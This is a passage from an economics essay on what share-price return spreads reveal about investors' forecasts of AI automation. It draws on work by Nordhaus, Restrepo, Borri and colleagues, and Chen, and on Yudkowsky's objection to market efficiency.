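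Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005, revised version) attributes the bubble to this mistake. The name suggests an alchemist who discovers how to make gold and calculates his fortune at the old price, forgetting that everyone else will soon make gold too.

A similar calculation for AI starts with Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI may eventually raise American GDP by about 15%. That is $4.7 trillion a year at the economy's present size, worth about $118 trillion today if the gain began at once and the discount rate exceeded growth by 4 percentage points. At Nordhaus's average, shareholders would receive $2.6 trillion of that $118 trillion. AI-related companies have already gained about $27 trillion in market value, or 23% of it, and a narrower count puts their gain at $14 trillion, or 12%. Sales abroad justify some of the difference, and part of the $27 trillion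 has nothing to do with AI. Even so, buyers of these shares seem to expect either that AI will raise GDP by much more than 15% or that companies will keep a far larger share of the gains than they have historically.

### When income goes to the owners of computing power

The historical estimate may not apply to an economy in which AI can do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where income would go in such an economy, using a model in which AI can perform any kind of work with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing.

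Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, as with producing energy or doing science. Other work, perhaps including live theatre, is "supplementary", and the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may still do some bottleneck work, along with supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

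Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to have computers do the same job. Wages don't fall to zero, and Restrepo finds that on average they are higher than before AI. But they stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where Q is the computing power available and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work. Suppose H is 100 units and each unit produces $1 of output. With 100 units of computers, the economy produces $200 and workers receive at most half. With 9,900 units, it produces $10,000 and workers receive at most 1%, although they still earn the same $100. As Q grows without limit, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

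By Restrepo's figures, this limit is a long way off. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, while a human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would take at least 80,000 times present capacity. AI might need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, so this is only a rough guide to how far off the limit is.

Restrepo assumes full competition, so an ordinary employer such as the insurer pays the market price for computing power, passes any remaining saving to its customers, and keeps none of the gains. The return spread between more and less exposed employers would therefore not reflect automation, even if all work were automated, though the spread between the owners of computing power and everyone else might be enormous.

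Existing shareholders' gains might also be smaller than the income figures suggest. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and doesn't consider the cost of building it. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that is worth $10 billion, it will receive a lot of income, but its existing shareholders are no richer. They gain only if the data centre is worth more than it cost, perhaps because the company has a chip design or an electricity connection that others can't get. Nearly all income could therefore go to computing power without an equally large rise in the share prices of the companies that own it today.

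### A range for the retained share

Early evidence from exposed companies suggests that shareholders keep a large share of the gains at first, and Nordhaus's work suggests that competitors then reduce it. Nordhaus found decline rates of 10% to 25% a year in earlier research. At those rates and a ρ of 4%, if shareholders start with between half and all of the saving, what they keep is worth between 7% and 29% of a permanent saving. The starting shares are a guess, since no one has measured them directly.

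With the historical average also taken into account, θ could plausibly be from about 2% to 30% for a typical exposed employer. It could be above that range for companies with valuable data and loyal customers, and it could be negative, once lost sales are counted, for companies whose customers can replace them with AI.

With the illustrative inputs used earlier, θ must be at least about 8% to produce the 5% spread that followed ChatGPT's release, even if AI immediately removes the entire cost of exposed work. So investors either expected shareholders to keep a share several times the historical average, or were reacting to something other than savings on labour. They may also have made the alchemist's mistake of overestimating how much they would keep, since prices reflect expected rather than actual gains. As θ rises from 8% to 30%, the implied saving on all labour costs falls from 35% to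 10%.

In the earlier benchmark scenario for transformative AI, a 5-point gap between labour-heavy and labour-light companies is consistent with a probability of about 9% at the top of the 2% to 30% range. At the bottom, even certainty would produce a gap of only 3.5 points.

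## Whether a spread is a revised forecast, a reward for risk or a slow reaction

Converting a return spread into a forecast assumes that prices moved because investors changed their minds about future profits. But exposed shares might also earn more because investors require extra return for the risk of holding them, or because investors take weeks to absorb news. A steady reward for risk contains no news about automation. If investors are reacting slowly, the spread does reflect a revised forecast, but measuring it too early will understate the revision.

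### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a new AI model makes exposed companies worth 3% more relative to others. If investors understand this at once, the exposed shares gain 3% within a day or so and then, on average, nothing more until further news arrives. If investors react slowly, the shares might gain 1% on the day and the other 2% over the next four weeks. If the shares carry a risk premium of 5% a year, they gain an additional 0.1% a week both before and after the release.

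Bad news would help distinguish a reward for risk from a slow reaction. Slow investors would keep selling exposed shares for weeks after it, while a risk premium would continue to accrue to shareholders. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a boom with little bad news.

The ChatGPT spread looks like a revised forecast, because Eisfeldt and colleagues found no obvious trend before the release and no reversal afterwards. The average weekly spread of 0.604% that Borri and colleagues found is harder to classify.

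### Release weeks and other weeks

Across 29 model releases by leading developers, companies whose shares rise with AI use outperformed those whose shares fall with it by 1.7% over five trading days around each release, or 0.9% after adjustment. Measured from five days before release, the gap reached about 3.5% and levelled off about five days after release. The levelling off is what we would expect if investors had revised their forecasts. But the gap began to open before release, perhaps because some people had early access, and kept widening for several days afterwards. The later widening could be a slow reaction or a response to new information, since outsiders need time to test a new model. Across 36 releases by other developers, the gap reached only about 2%.

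Borri and colleagues also recalculated the weekly spread without the weeks in which a leading developer released a model. It fell to 34.3 basis points, with a t-statistic of 2.15. When they excluded the other developers' release weeks as well, it was 33.1 basis points, with a t-statistic of 1.68.

The published averages also imply what happened in the weeks they removed. The last column assumes that the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks of the 108:

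| | All weeks | Without leading developers' release weeks | Implied average in release weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth (shares rise with AI use) | 0.44% | 0.37% | about 0.65% |
| Bottom fifth (shares fall with AI use) | −0.16% | 0.02% | about −0.67% |
| Spread | 0.60% | 0.34% | about 1.3% |

On these figures, release weeks made up 27% of the sample but 58% of the total return. Shares in the companies that AI seems to hurt fell in release weeks and were roughly flat in other weeks. That would happen if each new model led investors to lower their profit forecasts for those companies.

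The comparison is imprecise because release weeks were much more volatile. The published t-statistics imply that the difference of about 1 percentage point between release weeks and other weeks has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. A risk premium could also build up mainly in release weeks if investors know a release is coming and want extra return for holding exposed shares through it.

The weeks without a release don't isolate a risk premium either, because investors can revise their forecasts whenever a company reports earnings, announces layoffs or publishes figures on how many customers use its AI products. Borri and colleagues therefore leave both explanations open. They take the large reactions around releases as a sign of changing expectations, and infer from the spread in other weeks that release news can't explain the whole spread.

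A slow reaction seems less likely, at least in its usual form. Investors are generally slowest to react to news about small companies, which few analysts follow, yet this spread halves when all companies are weighted equally. Ordinary momentum doesn't explain it either, since adjusting for momentum barely reduces the spread. Exposure also still predicts returns after controlling for the previous month's return.

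Investors might still be slow to react to AI use in particular. They can't see OpenRouter's detailed records, so they may learn that customers are using more AI only when companies report their results. One test would compare the spread in weeks after unusually fast growth in AI use with the spread in weeks after unusually slow growth. If investors react slowly, the spread should be positive after fast growth and negative after slow growth, whereas a positive risk premium should appear after both.

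### Why two years of a boom cannot settle the average

The spread's t-statistic implies that the portfolio's weekly returns have a standard deviation of about 2.2%, or 16% a year. Its average return is about 31% a year before compounding, which is about twice its volatility. The American stock market's long-run average return above the risk-free rate has been less than half its volatility. If the whole spread were a reward for risk, investors would be passing up several times the usual reward for the same volatility.

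If the true premium were a more ordinary 5% a year and volatility stayed at 16%, detecting it would take about 41 years, the time needed for the average return to reach twice its standard error. Over 108 weeks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points a year, more than twice the premium.

A run of good news could account for much of the rest. Token use on OpenRouter grew by about 6% a week on average. If investors expected 4%, a typical week brought good news for the companies that benefit from AI. The index of AI use can't show this, because the researchers scale it so that average growth over the sample counts as zero.

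With returns this volatile, an average weekly gain of 0.604% corresponds to gains in about 61% of weeks, so AI wouldn't have had to beat expectations every week. Investors with accurate forecasts would still rarely be surprised that often in the same direction for two years. But researchers are studying AI because it has done better than most people expected, and few would have built such an index for a technology that disappointed.

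Borri and colleagues describe their estimates as realized return differences from an early and fast-moving phase of AI's spread. They ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws blocks of weeks from the sample to see how much the average varies, and got a range of 0.24% to 0.97% a week. This gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual weeks, but all the blocks come from the same boom, so it can't show how the portfolio would do in a slump.

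The exposures were also changing. Over the whole sample, shares in companies that sell software by subscription rose by a statistically insignificant 0.18% when the AI index was one standard deviation above average. In the final quarter, the corresponding rise was 0.96%. One quarter is very little data, but a stock whose exposure changes this quickly is unlikely to earn a steady premium for it.

### Whether AI risk should raise or lower returns

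If part of the spread is a risk premium, that premium could be positive or negative, depending on how AI affects the people who own shares. If rapid progress makes them richer, shares that rise with AI pay off when their owners least need the money, so investors should demand a higher average return. If AI takes away their income, the same shares pay off when money is short, so investors should accept a lower average return, as people do with insurance.

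Some earlier research on technology points to a negative premium. According to Borri and colleagues, Kogan and Papanikolaou inferred that investors accept lower returns on companies that benefit from improvements in capital equipment. In Papanikolaou's model, such an improvement draws resources into investment, which leaves less to consume today, but it also raises expected growth. The news of higher growth can earn a positive premium if people prefer to learn about their future early, so the sign of the overall premium depends on which effect is larger.

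The positive spread for AI exposure may reflect a different kind of shock from equipment improvements. The AI index has almost no correlation with the usual measure of those improvements, and the spread stays at 49 to 52 basis points after the researchers control for that measure and the standard factors.

### AI shares as insurance

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models the insurance motive. Each year a typical household faces a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main example, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it falls by half, so the household consumes 25% less.

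The winners are people who own private AI capital, such as founders' stakes, which the household can't buy. Listed AI shares are the nearest substitute. Dividends on listed AI shares rise from 15% of the economy to 32%. Because the economy also grows by half, these dividends become 3.2 times as large, while dividends on other shares rise by 20%.

Having lost a quarter of its consumption, the household values an extra dollar 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much as before, where 4 is its degree of risk aversion. It therefore pays far more for AI shares than their expected dividends alone would justify. The table compares Chen's price-dividend ratios with those of a household that has the same forecasts but values a dollar equally whether or not the singularity happens:

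| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, worried household | Other shares, worried household | AI shares, indifferent household | Other shares, indifferent household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

If the yearly chance rises from 0.5% to 1%, the worried household bids up AI shares by 71% and other shares by 20%, which is a return spread of 51 percentage points. The same news produces a spread of about 10 points with the indifferent household. A researcher who assumed that investors were indifferent would attribute the other 41 points to higher expected profits, when they come from a greater fear of losing income.

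If AI shares are expensive because they insure against a singularity, they earn a poor return in years without one. With a 1% chance of a singularity, they return about 5.8% in such a year, while other shares return about 9.7%. A portfolio that buys AI shares and shorts the others would lose almost 4% a year until the singularity arrived, whereas Borri and colleagues' portfolio gained.

These results don't necessarily conflict. If fear of AI grew between 2024 and 2026, the shares that insure against it would have risen even as their expected returns fell. Green investments rose in a similar way as concern about the climate grew.

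The two studies also concern different risks. Ordinary growth in AI use may be good for most shareholders even if a singularity would be bad for them, so exposure to ordinary growth could earn a positive premium and exposure to a singularity a negative one. When the researchers sort companies by exposure to the use of AI agents, which is closer to full automation than chatting is, the spread is only 2.4 basis points a week, compared with 46.1 for other AI use. The weekly spread is therefore poor evidence about what investors pay or demand for exposure to AI that replaces them.

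Chen's numbers are illustrative, and some don't fit actual prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield of 1.06% in May 2026 means it traded at about 94 times dividends, far above any ratio in the table. The results are also very sensitive to the assumptions. If the singularity multiplies total consumption by ten and leaves the household with a twentieth of its former share, the model gives no finite price for AI shares. A 20% chance that the singularity causes extinction has the opposite effect, lowering the ratio from 26.5 to 20.5, because the household can't benefit from the insurance if it doesn't survive.

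An AI system wrote most of the paper. In a preface written without AI, Chen warns that the proposition about households blocking AI development is wrong as stated, but the price calculations don't depend on it.

A more serious doubt is whether the people who set share prices need this insurance. Wealthy households own most shares and rely less on wages, so AI might make many of them richer. The insurance should also lose value as the public gains access to private AI capital. If the model is right, when a large AI developer lists on the stock market, investors should pay less for other AI shares as protection.

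### Whether prices contain a forecast of transformative AI

Chow and colleagues assumed in 2023 that investors had weighed the chance of transformative AI and found it small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, objected in comments on their post that the market had "no actual opinion" about that possibility.

On this view, prices anticipate events because far-sighted traders expect to profit when others come to agree with them. A trader who foresees a pandemic can buy protection cheaply and sell it once others are alarmed. But a bond trader who bets that AI will kill everyone collects nothing if the bet is right, because nobody is left to agree, and may lose their job if it is wrong.

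Yudkowsky concludes that prices show only whether traders expect others to become convinced in time. He contrasts AI with an asteroid, which everyone could see coming while there was still time to trade.

A simpler version of the objection is that traders didn't have even a rough estimate of the probability of transformative AI, so prices had no estimates to combine. That was easier to believe in January 2023 than it is now. Since then, Goldman Sachs has published estimates of what AI will add to profits, and a scenario about mass layoffs circulated widely during the software sell-off of early 2026. But an investor can worry about software companies' sales next year without having a view on whether AI will do most human work by 2040.

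Even an investor with a definite view may have little reason to trade on it if AI will make money matter less. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI does most work and $100 otherwise, and investors put the chance of the first outcome at 10%. The price depends on how much they would value a dollar in that future:

| Value of a dollar if AI does most work, compared with a dollar otherwise | Share price | Probability an observer would infer by ignoring this difference |
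|---|---|---|
| Five times as much, because AI has taken their income | $171 | 36% |
| The same | $120 | 10% |
| A tenth as much, because AI has made them rich | $102 | 1% |

All three groups of investors hold the same forecast. The first row again reflects the insurance motive, and the last reflects the argument that investors can't profit from being right. In the extreme case, where money becomes worthless, the price stays at $100 however confident they are.

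Defenders of market efficiency reply that a trader doesn't have to hold the investment until AI transforms everything. If AI speeds up economic growth or causes visible accidents before then, other investors will notice, and those who bought early can sell to them at a profit. Not everyone has to be far-sighted, since a fairly small number of well-funded traders can move a price. If the whole market is ignoring an important probability, the first people to estimate it should make a lot of money. Chow and colleagues estimate the potential gain in US government bonds alone at about $1 trillion.

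Large opportunities for profit have persisted before, however. Yudkowsky points out that some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but didn't have enough money to move the wider market beforehand. He also argues that the market was slow to react to Covid. American shares began to fall around 20 February 2020, weeks after some people online had started to prepare for a pandemic. Defenders of market efficiency answer that the fall began just as outbreaks appeared in several countries outside China and it was becoming clear that containment had failed. The case is hard to judge because the shares later recovered, and anyone who bought at the peak and waited made money.

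The objection is weaker for return spreads than for government bonds. People who expected AI to improve have already made large profits on chipmakers' shares, without waiting for AI to transform anything. An employer that saves money by automating will report higher earnings within a few quarters, so a trader who predicted this profits while money still matters. Traders therefore have good reason to forecast automation that will affect profits in the next few years.

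Investors have less reason to study what AI will do in twenty years if they expect no sign of it in the next five. A fund manager who bets on AI's long-run effects may be right about the technology but lose clients long before the price moves.
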